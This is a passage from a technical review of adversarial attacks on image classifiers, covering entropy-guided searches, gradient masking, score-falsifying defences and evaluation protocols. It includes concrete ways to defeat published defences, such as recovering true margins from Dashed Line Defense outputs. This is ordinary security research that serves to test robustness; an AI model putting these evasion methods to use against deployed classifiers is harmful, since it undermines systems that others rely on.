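A small span can also result from poor confidence estimates. The ResNet-18 has one of the smallest spans, but its confidence was already 39 points too low before any attack. A classifier that gave every class the same probability for every image would have a span of zero and be useless. Dividing all the logits by a large number would also shrink the span without changing any predicted label. Evaluations should therefore always report the span alongside a measure of calibration on clean images.

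The neural ODE seems to do best, but Ledda and colleagues call its result unreliable because such models are known to mask their gradients. They suggest checking it with transfer attacks. A score-based search for high and low entropy would be another check.

A separate test used entropy to tell the 8,000 CIFAR-10 images from 800 images of classes that the networks had never seen. Without an attack, the WideResNet gave an unfamiliar image a higher entropy than an ordinary one 84% of the time. After an over-confidence attack on the unfamiliar images at ε = 8/255, this fell to 35%, worse than guessing. For the other five networks, it fell from 82–84% to 64–68%. Adversarial training clearly left these five with some protection, but entropy still ranked the two images wrongly about a third of the time, which makes it a poor filter.

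### Networks that average over many weights

A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. To classify an image, it averages the predictions from many sampled sets of weights. If the predictions disagree, the average has high entropy, which should help identify images unlike the training data.

In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked this signal. They trained a small Bayesian neural network on MNIST's handwritten digits, then tested it on digits and on notMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J. Before the attack, the network's predictions tended to have low entropy on digits and high entropy on letters, as they should. The attack raised entropy on the digits and lowered it on the letters.

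To raise entropy, Arce and colleagues minimise the squared distance between the average prediction and the uniform one:

J = Σₖ (p̄ₖ − 1/C)²

where p̄ₖ is the average probability of class k. The gradient of J is a product of two averages, one for the prediction and one for how it changes with the pixels. The attacker estimates each from a separate set of sampled weights, because using the same samples for both would bias the result. Like entropy, J is almost flat when the average prediction is nearly certain.

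With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attack raised entropy on the digits so much that the network could barely detect unfamiliar images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget allows a typical change of only about 5 grey levels per pixel. Lowering entropy on the letters was harder, but at the same budget the attack nearly removed the difference in entropy between digits and letters.

Arce and colleagues also simulated a filter that keeps the images with the lowest entropy from an equal mix of digits and letters. Without an attack, it kept mostly digits, and accuracy on the kept images was high. After the attack, accuracy fell sharply whatever share of images the filter kept. A second attack, which pushes the whole predictive distribution towards a chosen target, gave similar results, and raising entropy was again easier than lowering it.

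The network had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and a larger one might behave differently. But the experiment shows that averaging over weights does not by itself protect a model. A linear regression example in the same paper, with ten training points, suggests one way such attacks work. The attack that raised uncertainty mostly moved inputs away from the training data, to places where the model had little evidence.

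### What ordinary attacks do to entropy

Attacks that aim only for a wrong label also change entropy, often lowering it. PGD on the cross-entropy loss keeps perturbing the image after it crosses the decision boundary, so the wrong class may end up with nearly all the probability.

In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) measured this for CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes. They ran PGD, AutoAttack (Croce and Hein's ensemble) and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on 16 datasets, with a budget of one grey level (ε = 1/255). All three attacks reduced both accuracy and entropy on most of the datasets, so CLIP was typically more certain even though its average accuracy had fallen from 64% to a few per cent.

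The scale of CLIP's logits probably contributes. CLIP divides the similarity between image and text by a temperature. At the temperature of 0.01 that the paper mentions, a lead of 0.05 in similarity becomes a logit margin of 5. With two classes, that gives an entropy of 0.04.

Entropy doesn't fall under every attack. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, compared several attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Attacks that raised the classification loss further tended to leave a lower entropy. The exceptions were mainly DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which look for small changes and tend to stop close to the boundary, where the classifier is still undecided. (Lu and colleagues ran their version of the latter for 100 steps within a fixed budget, which may be why it lowered entropy there.)

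A filter that rejects uncertain images would therefore miss many PGD examples, but it could catch examples near the decision boundary and many HEIS examples.

### A defence that expects low entropy

Ma and colleagues built a defence called REAL on this pattern. It extends an existing defence, SOAP, which tries to undo attacks by slightly altering each image before classifying it. The alterations are meant to improve the network's performance on an auxiliary task that it learned alongside classification, such as giving the same prediction after the image is rotated.

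REAL works as follows:

1. It usually begins with a check, and leaves the image alone if its auxiliary loss and entropy are both below typical values for clean images.
2. Otherwise it changes the image to lower the auxiliary loss and raise entropy, which should pull a confident mistake back towards the decision boundary.
3. It then changes the image to lower both the auxiliary loss and entropy, which should settle the prediction, ideally on the correct class.
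4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to five rounds, stopping early if the image looks clean, or if the label has changed and the auxiliary loss is low.

The weight on entropy depends on V, the image's entropy as a share of the maximum. It is 0.25(1 − V)² in step 2 and 0.25V² in step 3. At V = 0.1, the weights are 0.20 in step 2 and 0.0025 in step 3, so the defence strongly counteracts a confident prediction. At V = 0.8, they are 0.01 and 0.16.

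These are the accuracies for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 84.1% | 51.0% | 51.4% | 74.0% | 70.4% |
| SOAP with REAL | 78.8% | 58.3% | 62.4% | 85.8% | 70.5% |

REAL helped most against PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it lowered clean accuracy by five points and more than quadrupled computing time. Much of the improvement comes from the auxiliary task. When Ma and colleagues removed it and kept only the two entropy steps, accuracy was 23.5% under PGD and 44.7% on clean images.

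AutoAttack is normally stronger than PGD, so it is suspicious that it did less damage here. An attack made for the network alone may simply not carry over to the network and defence together. Ma and colleagues therefore also tested attackers who know the defence. One of these attacks maximises

L − L_aux + σH

where L is the classification loss, L_aux the auxiliary loss and σ the weight on entropy. The attacker looks for a misclassified image that does well on the auxiliary task and has high entropy, contrary to what REAL expects.

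Raising σ strengthened the attack up to a point and then weakened it. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the gradients of entropy and classification loss, which agree at first and later diverge. This fits the two-class case, where maximizing entropy moves the image back toward the boundary once it has crossed.

An attacker who knows the defence can try several values of σ and keep whichever works best for each image. The need to choose σ carefully is therefore not a convincing sign that the defence is hard to exploit, although they take it as one. The attack also rewards only high entropy, even though step 1 lets low-entropy images through untouched. An attacker could instead look for a confident mistake with a low auxiliary loss.

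A stronger test used BPDA, which approximates the steps of a defence that have no usable derivative. Under this attack, the ResNet18 with SOAP was only 3.6% accurate. REAL added about 15 points, which still left accuracy far below the 58% or more in the table.

### Entropy with and without a gradient

Ledda, Arce, Ma and their colleagues all change entropy by following gradients, while HEIS changes it by comparing random candidates. Either kind of search can use entropy as its criterion, so a high-entropy image does not show that the attack was gradient-free.

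Square Attack, for instance, would need few changes to become an under-confidence attack. It would keep each candidate that raises H without changing the label, and stop once H passes the threshold at which the system defers to a person. High entropy with the right label would then be a success, although it counts as a failure when HEIS is used to find misclassifications. An over-confidence attack would instead keep candidates that lower H.

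*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing* (2023) describes a model-copying attack that combines label-only access to the target with gradient access to a surrogate trained to imitate it. The attacker generates queries by gradient ascent on the surrogate's entropy, which produces images near the surrogate's decision boundary. The paper calls these images high-entropy examples. The attacker can use the target's labels for them to find where the surrogate's boundary is wrong.

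## When search without gradients matches or beats gradient attacks

A tester with full access to a model rarely gains much from a search that ignores its gradients, unless those gradients are missing or misleading or the perturbation budget doesn't suit small steps. Several recent defences instead hinder search by falsifying the scores it relies on, while leaving the gradients intact.

### The ordinary case

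On an undefended network, a gradient attack needs very little computation. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) reduced the robust accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to zero with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Square Attack also fooled a similar network on every image, but it needed 119 queries on average and a larger ε of 0.05. Fu and colleagues gave Square Attack 2,500 queries per image on ImageNet, also at ε = 0.05. It reduced accuracy to 1.6% on a WideResNet but only to 15.1% on MaxViT, which is partly a vision transformer.

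A search can come close to PGD on a network trained to resist attacks, but at a very high price. One example uses simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, a score-based attack that estimates the gradient as

ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ · ( L(x + δvᵢ) − L(x − δvᵢ) ) / 2δ

where each vᵢ is a random list of +1s and −1s, one per pixel value, and δ is the size of the change. This is almost the same as NES, which draws its directions from a normal distribution. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, one SPSA estimate takes only two queries however large the image is. As with NES, though, the attacker has to average many.

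*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) ran SPSA for 40 steps with 8,192 directions per step. The network kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. The two attacks reached similar margins on most images, and SPSA rarely did better.

NES and PGD had such close results because, under the linear model used for NES, the estimated gradient is close to the true one. With 8,192 directions and a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine between the two is about 0.85. At two queries per direction, each step takes 16,384 queries, and the whole attack takes about 655,000 per image. PGD doesn't need these queries because it computes the gradient exactly.

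### Masked gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined a form of gradient masking that results from how a defence works. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three types:

- Shattered gradients occur when a step of the defence is not differentiable or is numerically unstable, so the derivative is missing or wrong.
- Stochastic gradients occur when the defence randomly changes the network or the image, so the gradient differs each time.
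- Vanishing or exploding gradients often occur when the defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times, which makes it behave like an extremely deep network.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of 16 values spaced 17 grey levels apart. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Square Attack isn't affected much, because it moves pixel values between 8 grey levels below the original and 8 above, and about 94% of those moves cross a rounding threshold. SPSA can also work if δ is large enough. With δ = 0.01, it compares values about 5 grey levels apart, and 30% of those pairs fall on different sides of a threshold.

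Athalye and his co-authors studied nine defences that a leading conference had accepted in 2018, and they circumvented seven. Their attacks still used gradients, with three new techniques, one for each type of obfuscated gradient. One of these, BPDA, later removed most of the protection offered by REAL. A tester who discovers masking can therefore often repair the gradient attack, and a search is most useful for discovering the masking.

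*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato et al., 2018) introduced SPSA as an attack for this purpose and found that it reliably produced adversarial examples. The paper also tested NES and ZOO and concluded that the choice of gradient-free method was relatively unimportant, since any successful attack proves that the errors exist. That is reasonable if queries are practically unlimited, but the choice matters a lot with a limit of a few thousand, as the large gap between Bandits and Square Attack shows.

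SPSA then became a common check for gradient masking. If it finds clearly more errors than PGD, the model is probably masking its gradients. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* takes the close agreement between SPSA and PGD as evidence against masking, but SPSA, like NES, can fail along with PGD if the loss around the image is flat or slopes the wrong way. Agreement is therefore good evidence that the derivatives are computed correctly, but weaker evidence that they lead to the nearest errors.

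HEIS doesn't use derivatives, so it doesn't depend on their being accurate, and its noise is large enough to cross most rounding thresholds. But DeRidder's tests didn't include a gradient attack for comparison, so they can't show whether HEIS finds errors that gradient masking hides.

### Classifiers without derivatives

Some classifiers have no useful derivative anywhere. In a decision forest, for instance, many decision trees vote on the label, and the output changes only when an input value crosses a threshold in one of the trees. PGD can't run on such a model, although an attacker could run it on a differentiable surrogate and transfer the results. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) recommends SPSA for non-differentiable models.

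A search against a classifier that counts votes, such as a random forest, has to take steps large enough to change some votes. If all 100 trees in a forest vote for the correct class, entropy is zero and stays there until a candidate changes a vote. If one tree switches to any other class, entropy rises to 0.056. The same switch reduces the margin between vote counts from 100 to 98, so entropy provides no earlier signal than the margin does. DeRidder tested HEIS only on neural networks, so it has no results on classifiers of this kind.

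### Imbalanced gradients

Correctly computed gradients can also mislead an attack. An attacker reduces the margin by lowering the true class's logit and raising the strongest rival's, and the margin's gradient combines the two effects. Ma, Huang and colleagues call gradients imbalanced when one effect dominates the other and sends the attack in a poor direction.

They illustrate this with an image that has a single pixel value, which starts at 0 and can move between −2 and 2. Suppose that moving right lowers the true logit by 3 per unit and the rival's logit by 1. The margin then falls by 2 per unit, so PGD moves right to the limit at 2, where the label is still correct. The adversarial example is at −2, where the rival's logit is high enough to win. A search that compared the two ends directly would choose −2, but SPSA with a small δ would make the same mistake as PGD.

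Ma, Huang and colleagues measured the imbalance in real networks using only the pixel values where the two effects oppose each other. They summed the gradient over the values where the true class's effect is stronger, did the same where the rival's is stronger, and divided the larger total by the smaller. They then attacked five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD. Raising only the rival's logit worked better than lowering the full margin on the four networks with a high ratio, but worse on the one with a low ratio.

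Their remedy is a gradient attack called Margin Decomposition. It starts each run with one of the two effects, alternating between them across restarts, and finishes with the full margin. It reduced the robust accuracy of six of 17 defences by over two percentage points more than the best earlier single attack did. Ma, Huang and colleagues identify label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain, as one of the main causes.

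Replacing the margin with entropy as the criterion wouldn't solve this problem. With two classes, entropy rises exactly when the margin falls, as long as the label is correct, so a search with small steps would also move right in the example. HEIS might avoid the problem because its noise makes large jumps within the budget, but this needs testing on the six affected defences.

### Changing only a few pixels

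Gradient attacks are poorly suited to an L0 budget, which limits only the number of changed pixels. The gradient predicts the effect of a small change to every pixel, while the attacker needs large changes to a few. A version of PGD for this budget might take a step and then undo all but the ten largest changes. It may keep undoing the change to a pixel that would matter only at full brightness, so the pixel never gets that bright.

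The attacker also has to choose which pixels to change, and a CIFAR-10 image has about 3 × 10²³ different sets of ten pixels. Random searches such as Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack search these sets directly, keeping those that improve the score. BruSLeAttack takes its replacement colours from a fixed synthetic image and uses the results of earlier changes to decide which pixels to try next.

*Random Logit Scaling* reports how well BruSLeAttack does on undefended networks:

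| Network | Pixels changed | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 of 1,024 | 99.1% | 98 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 30 of 1,024 | 100% | 22 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 100 of 50,176 | 100% | 425 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 300 of 50,176 | 100% | 160 |

Random search works well on this problem, but the table has no gradient attack to compare it with. HEIS adds noise to every pixel, so it isn't suitable for a sparse budget. Entropy could replace the usual criterion in a sparse search, but it would have the same drawbacks as elsewhere.

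### Why AutoAttack includes a random search

AutoAttack, the ensemble by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, their improved PGD, with different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth is Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The first three follow gradients, so one fault in the gradients could make all three fail. Square Attack would still work because it doesn't use gradients.

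Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, give AutoAttack results for four versions of a small CIFAR-10 network with six layers. The columns show accuracy in the order in which the attacks appear in their results:

| Training | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB, targeted | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
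| Ordinary | 90.8% | 15.4% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | 87.0% | 24.9% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 19.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.6% | 16.7% | 13.7% | 13.7% | 12.0% |
| Reinforcement learning and adversarial | 86.3% | 36.3% | 35.4% | 35.4% | 32.4% |

AutoAttack normally runs its attacks in sequence, each on only the images that survived the earlier ones. The identical figures for targeted Auto-PGD and FAB suggest that these results are cumulative. If so, FAB fooled no additional images, while Square Attack fooled another two to three per cent of the images on every network, including the ordinary one. If the columns show separate attacks, Square Attack was the strongest on all four networks, which would be surprising. Either way, Square Attack found errors that targeted Auto-PGD missed, though a few more restarts of Auto-PGD might have found some of them.

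### Networks trained by reinforcement learning

The last two networks in the table, the main subject of the paper, are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards. The network chooses a label for each training image and receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Half the time it chooses at random, and otherwise it draws the label from its predicted probabilities. Training raises the probability of the labels that earned a reward.

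The network gets the same gradient as in ordinary cross-entropy training when the chosen label is correct, and no gradient when it is wrong. It therefore learns more slowly, and Zou and colleagues trained it for 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100. Some of the effects they found could come from the longer training.

PGD reduced accuracy to 5.0% on the ordinary network but only to 55.8% on the network trained this way. The difference was smaller on two harder datasets. Accuracy fell to 2.5% on the ordinary network and 13.1% on the new one for CIFAR-100, and to 5.7% and 18.0% for a 100-class version of ImageNet. Zou and colleagues also found that the cosine between successive gradients during the attack was about 0.8 on the ordinary network, so successive steps pointed in similar directions. On the new network it fell as low as about −0.2, so a step often partly undid the previous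 one.

The L2 budget of 7 should have raised suspicion, because it allows a typical change of 32 grey levels per pixel value. That is about as large as a HEIS perturbation at ε = 0.2, where noise alone lowers accuracy considerably. A gradient attack that takes 250 steps with this budget and still leaves 55.8% accuracy may have done little better than random noise.

The new network's apparent robustness did not hold up under other attacks. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 16.7% accuracy on the new network and 15.4% on the ordinary one, and after Square Attack the figures were 12.0% and 11.6%. The ordinary network kept more accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD, so AutoAttack probably had a smaller budget, which makes the new network's drop in accuracy more striking. The new network was also 48.8% accurate on PGD examples made on itself, but only 8.3% accurate on those made on the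 ordinary network. Since transfer normally weakens an attack, this result strongly suggests that the new network masks its gradients.

Zou and colleagues conclude from the Square Attack results that the gains are specific to attacks that depend on gradients. The table supports this for only some of those attacks, because Auto-PGD also depends on gradients and removed nearly all of the gain before Square Attack ran. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size during the attack, which should help when successive steps cancel out. A tester with only PGD and Square Attack would have needed Square Attack to discover the problem, but a better gradient attack was enough to reveal it.

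Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a more durable improvement. The network trained with both kept 32.4% accuracy after all four attacks, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone. But its accuracy was 22.6% on examples transferred from the adversarially trained network. That network was also a weak baseline, since PGD reduced its accuracy to 5%, the same as the ordinary network's. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed for their training method might expose further weaknesses.

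They also found that the reinforcement-learning network had higher predicted-class entropy under PGD than the ordinary network. They attribute this to the attack being too weak to push the network into confident mistakes. The result doesn't show how the network would fare against a search designed to raise entropy, which they did not run.

### When the scores mislead the search

Three defences from 2026 alter the scores that a classifier returns but keep its predicted label. An attacker with full access can ignore such a defence and run PGD on the network underneath. A score-based search does much worse. These are the success rates of Square Attack at ε = 0.05:

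| Defence and network | No defence | With defence | Best adaptive attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Logit Scaling, factor 0.5–10, ResNet-18 | 100% | 59.9% | 74.1% |
| Random Logit Scaling, factor 0.5–1,000, ResNet-18 | 100% | 43.1% | 75.7% |
| Dashed Line Defense, WideResNet-50 | 98.4% | 27.7% | 39.1% |
| Gradient Confusion Defense, ViT-B/16 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 30.1% |

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. The main tests allowed different numbers of queries per image (10,000 for Random Logit Scaling, 2,500 for Dashed Line Defense and 1,000 for Gradient Confusion Defense), so the rows can't be used to rank the defences.

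**Random Logit Scaling** multiplies all the logits by a factor m, which it draws afresh for every query. The ratio between any two probabilities becomes

p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^m

Changing m changes the entropy but not the label, because a ratio above 1 stays above 1 for every positive m. The unaltered ship photograph has an entropy of 1.95 when m is 0.5, 1.05 when m is 1 and 0.005 when m is 5. Its misclassified copy has an entropy of 1.38 when m is 1 but 0.67 when m is 2. A search for high entropy could therefore prefer the original photograph to a successful adversarial example because of the values of m it drew.

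With two classes, entropy depends only on m times the margin, so the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose m is uniform between 0.5 and 10 and a candidate lowers the true margin from 1.5 to 1.4. The random factors reverse the ranking 46% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. Even if the candidate lowers the margin to 0.5, the ranking is wrong 13% of the time. A search that ranks candidates by the margin has the same problem. Square Attack also keeps the score of its current image, so one draw of m near 0.5 can produce such a good score that real improvements rarely beat it.

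HEIS avoids this by rescoring its current image. But with one noisy copy per candidate, it would mostly select whichever candidate got the smallest scaling factor, so the search would be close to a noise-only control. Using more copies would average out some of the randomness. At large perturbation budgets, the defence might not help much even if it made the selection useless. When *Random Logit Scaling* doubled the budget to ε = 0.1, Square Attack still fooled the defended ResNet-18 on 85–94% of the images.

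The paper's adaptive attack repeats each query and averages the outputs. With the narrower range of factors, averaging 10 queries per step gave a success rate of 55.5%, and averaging 100 gave 74.1%. An attack using the DLR, which the paper doesn't test, wouldn't need this averaging. The defence returns scaled logits, and the DLR doesn't depend on their scale, so a single query gives the same value as it would without the defence. An entropy-guided search could use the same correction by dividing the logits by z₁ − z₃ before applying the softmax.

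**Dashed Line Defense**, by Fu and colleagues, changes the gap between the two highest scores according to a fixed rule. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6 and each interval into thin slices. For a margin M between 0 and 6, alternate slices return 1.8 + 0.7M and 1.8 − 0.3M. These are some examples:

| True margin | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
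| Returned margin | 3.90 | 3.83 | 0.96 | 3.20 | 2.50 | 1.53 | 1.87 |

When a search reaches a true margin of 2.8, the returned margin is 0.96. Every smaller true margin above zero gives a higher returned margin, so the search rejects any step that reduces the true margin further until a jump changes the label. With two classes, an entropy-guided search would stop at the same place, because entropy is highest where the returned margin is smallest.

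Fu and colleagues designed the rule to resist an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, AAA, which bends the returned margin in a regular pattern. The attack starts accepting worse scores whenever it stops making progress, then switches back. In *Random Logit Scaling*, this tactic raised Square Attack's success against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%. The tactic hardly helped against Dashed Line Defense, where the WideResNet kept 71.9% accuracy.

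The most successful adaptive attack was simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but less often as the search goes on. It reduced the defended network's accuracy to 60.9%. However, it reduced the undefended network's accuracy only to 58.1%, while the plain attack reduced it to 1.6%. Because simulated annealing works so badly even without a defence, its result is weak evidence of how strong the defence is.

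The published rule also appears to be reversible. Within the interval from 0 to 6, one formula returns values of at least 1.8 and the other returns values of at most 1.8. An attacker who sees 0.96 therefore knows which formula applied and can calculate the true margin, (1.8 − 0.96) / 0.3 = 2.8. The same is true in the other intervals. The attacker needs to know the interval length and the constant 1.8, but might be able to estimate both from many returned scores. None of the four search rules that Fu and colleagues tested recovers the margin this way.

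**Gradient Confusion Defense**, by Javeri and colleagues, solves a small optimisation problem for each query. It uses the network's gradients to alter the probabilities so that, as the pixels change, the gap between the top two appears to change in a different direction from the real one. The alterations can total at most 0.5. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the defence reduced Square Attack's success from 99.4% to 30.7% under an L∞ budget and from 87.8% to 4.2% under an L2 budget. It adds about 15% to the time taken to classify an image.

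Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16. One averages ten repeated queries, which can't help because the defence returns the same answer each time, and it succeeded on 24.0% of images. The other, the switching tactic that worked against AAA, succeeded on 30.1%. They present 30.1% as the worst case, but the plain attack had already succeeded on 33.8%. An adaptive attack that does worse than the plain one hasn't found a way to exploit the defence, so its lower success rate isn't strong evidence of robustness.

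The defence's effect on entropy is hard to predict, because the defence distorts the gap between the top two probabilities, while entropy depends on the probabilities of all the classes. None of the three papers tests an entropy-guided search.

All three defences leave label-only attacks unaffected, as the papers on Random Logit Scaling and Dashed Line Defense acknowledge. *Random Logit Scaling* argues that such attacks need far more queries, but that isn't always a serious obstacle. HopSkipJump succeeded about 70% of the time on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries, a higher rate than the plain Square Attack achieved against Random Logit Scaling on ResNet-18. The Square Attack had a larger perturbation budget and ten times as many queries, although the networks were different. An attacker who suspects that a service falsifies its scores therefore has reason to try a label-only attack.

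## Setting up an evaluation and judging its result

Several doubts about HEIS come from choices made before the first query, such as using a budget of 0.2, sampling only 100 ImageNet images and omitting a noise-only control. A tester who makes these choices in a fixed order, before seeing any results, is less likely to pick settings that make the attack look better.

### The order of work

1. Fix the access and the norm. Write down whether the attacker sees the full model, all the scores, a few scores or only the label.
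2. Choose a budget that others have used, such as L∞ with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Add a smaller or larger one if it answers a question, but keep the common one.
3. Select the images by a rule that ignores the attack, such as the first 1,000 in the test set. Record which ones the network labels correctly, and attack only those.
4. Set a query limit. Every image that the classifier sees counts towards it, including noisy copies, label checks, restarts and the search for a first misclassified image.
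5. Run the controls on a small subset, where mistakes are cheap.
6. Run the attack. For each image, save the altered copy and the number of queries before the first wrong label.
7. Round the saved copies to whole grey levels, check that they are within the budget, and classify them again. Count only the ones that still get a wrong label.
8. Report the settings, the software version, the total number of runs and the result for each image.

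Step 7 matters because attack programs often return the wrong image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks and found that many programs return the last image they tried, even if an earlier one was better. HEIS as published has the same fault. The benchmark puts the network inside a wrapper that counts every pass and keeps the best adversarial example. A tester can use the same kind of wrapper for a search without gradients.

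### What the numbers measure

DeRidder reports that HEIS reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network from 91% to 11%. To convert this to a success rate on the images that the network first classified correctly, divide the drop by the starting accuracy:

(91 − 11) / 91 = 88%

This success rate is a minimum, because HEIS may correct some images that the network first got wrong. If two of the remaining 11 points came from such images, only nine would come from images that resisted the attack, so the success rate would be 90% and the robust accuracy 9%. Step 3 avoids this ambiguity by leaving out images that the network misclassifies before the attack.

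Query counts are harder to summarise because failed attacks have no natural value. Suppose an attack with a limit of 10,000 queries fools four images after 10, 20, 40 and 3,000 queries and fails on a fifth. These are four possible summaries:

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 768 | 30 |
| All images, with the failure counted as 10,000 | 2,614 | 40 |

The median over all images is usually the most useful single figure. It doesn't change if the limit rises, provided the attack fools more than half the images, and a few very hard images can't dominate it. It should still appear next to the success rate.

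*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compares 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks, and reports the success rate with both the average and the median number of queries. To compare how well different networks resist attack, it also divides the average number of queries by the success rate. This ratio doesn't distinguish an attack that averages 250 queries and succeeds half the time from one that averages 500 queries and always succeeds, since both get a value of 500.

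A graph of success against queries avoids most of these problems. For each number q, it shows the share of images that the attack fooled within q queries. One attack may lead at 500 queries and another at 5,000, which a single summary figure would hide. A curve that is still rising at the query limit also shows that the limit, rather than the network's robustness, stopped the attack from fooling more images.

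Perturbation size is most informative for attacks designed to minimise it. Attacks with a fixed L∞ budget normally use all of it, so their L∞ size adds little information. Their L2 length is still worth reporting because a noise-only control has to match it.

### Controls and what their failures mean

| Control | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of the same size, without selection | Accuracy stays much higher than after the attack | Noise does most of the damage |
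| The same search with the margin in place of entropy | Entropy fools more images, if it is the better guide | Entropy has no advantage as a criterion |
| A gradient attack at the same budget | It fools at least as many images as the search | Masked gradients or a fault in the gradient attack |
| A larger budget | Accuracy falls, eventually to zero | A fault in the attack or too few queries |
| More queries | Success hardly changes | The query limit was too low |

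HEIS returns its final image without checking the label, so a fair noise-only control is one noisy copy of each original, with noise of the same size. An attack that checks the label at every query has an advantage over this control, because it can keep a rare image that is misclassified by chance. For such an attack, the tester should also run an unguided search that draws random noise up to the same query limit and stops at the first wrong label.

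If the search fools the classifier on clearly more images than the gradient attack does, the tester should try to fix the gradient attack before claiming that the search is stronger.

HEIS fails the larger-budget control because its CIFAR-10 accuracy figures levelled off near 10% instead of falling to zero. Cinà and colleagues apply the same test and treat a success rate below 100% with no distance limit as a sign that something is wrong. The worst implementation in their L∞ tests on CIFAR-10 reached only 42.9%.

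In Zheng and colleagues' tests of score-based attacks, Square Attack's success rate rose from 31% at ε = 1/255 to 100% at ε = 32/255. At the larger budget, every attack except NES reached 100%. NES reached 79%, so it failed to find adversarial examples for about a fifth of the images, although the other attacks found one for every image within the same budget.

Running too few iterations can also make an attack look weak. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers in *SoK* and tested a group of targeted transfer attacks that researchers usually run for 40 iterations. One of these attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time at 40 iterations and nearly 80% of the time when it ran for longer. They recommend running every attack until its success rate levels off.

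### A fixed budget or the smallest distance

HEIS and Square Attack search for an error within a fixed perturbation budget, while the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The first kind is usually measured by success rate at one budget and the second by median distance, so their results are not directly comparable.

The simplest solution is to record the distance the second kind of attack reaches on each image, and count a success at budget ε only if that distance is ε or less. If HopSkipJump gets within 5, 7, 12 and 30 grey levels of four images, it succeeds on two of them at 8/255 and three at 16/255. Both attacks must use the same norm, since an attack that minimises L2 may change a few pixels by more than an L∞ budget allows. Once the Boundary Attack finds a misclassified image, it always has one to return, so without this step its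 success rate would be close to 100% at any budget. DeRidder gives a single accuracy for the Boundary Attack on each network, which is comparable to the accuracy under HEIS at a given ε only if he applied that ε to both attacks.

The conversion also works in the other direction. To find the smallest budget at which Square Attack succeeds on an image, the tester can run it at 16/255, then at 8/255 if it succeeds or 24/255 if it fails, and so on. Five runs narrow 32 possible budgets to one. With a limit of 10,000 queries per run, the search can take up to 50,000 queries, all of which count toward the attack's query total.

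Cinà and colleagues used a search of this kind to compare both types of gradient attack, with a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They drew a curve of robust accuracy against ε for each attack and measured the area under it. Their score for an attack is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where ρ is clean accuracy, A is the area under the attack's curve, and A* is the area for an imaginary best attack that uses the smallest distance any tested attack found on each image. ε₀ is the budget at which this best attack has fooled every image.

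Suppose a network labels four images correctly, the best known distances are 2, 4, 6 and 8 grey levels, and an attack finds 3, 4, 9 and 8. Then ε₀ is 8. The areas are the average distances, with any distance above 8 counted as 8, so A* is 5 and A is 5.75. The attack's score is (8 − 5.75)/(8 − 5), or 75%. The score depends on which other attacks are in the test, because adding a stronger attack lowers A* and therefore the scores of the others.

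No attack scored 100% on this measure, so even the best one missed some of the smallest perturbations. Auto-PGD came close, with 97.5% on CIFAR-10 under L∞, although it was designed for fixed budgets.

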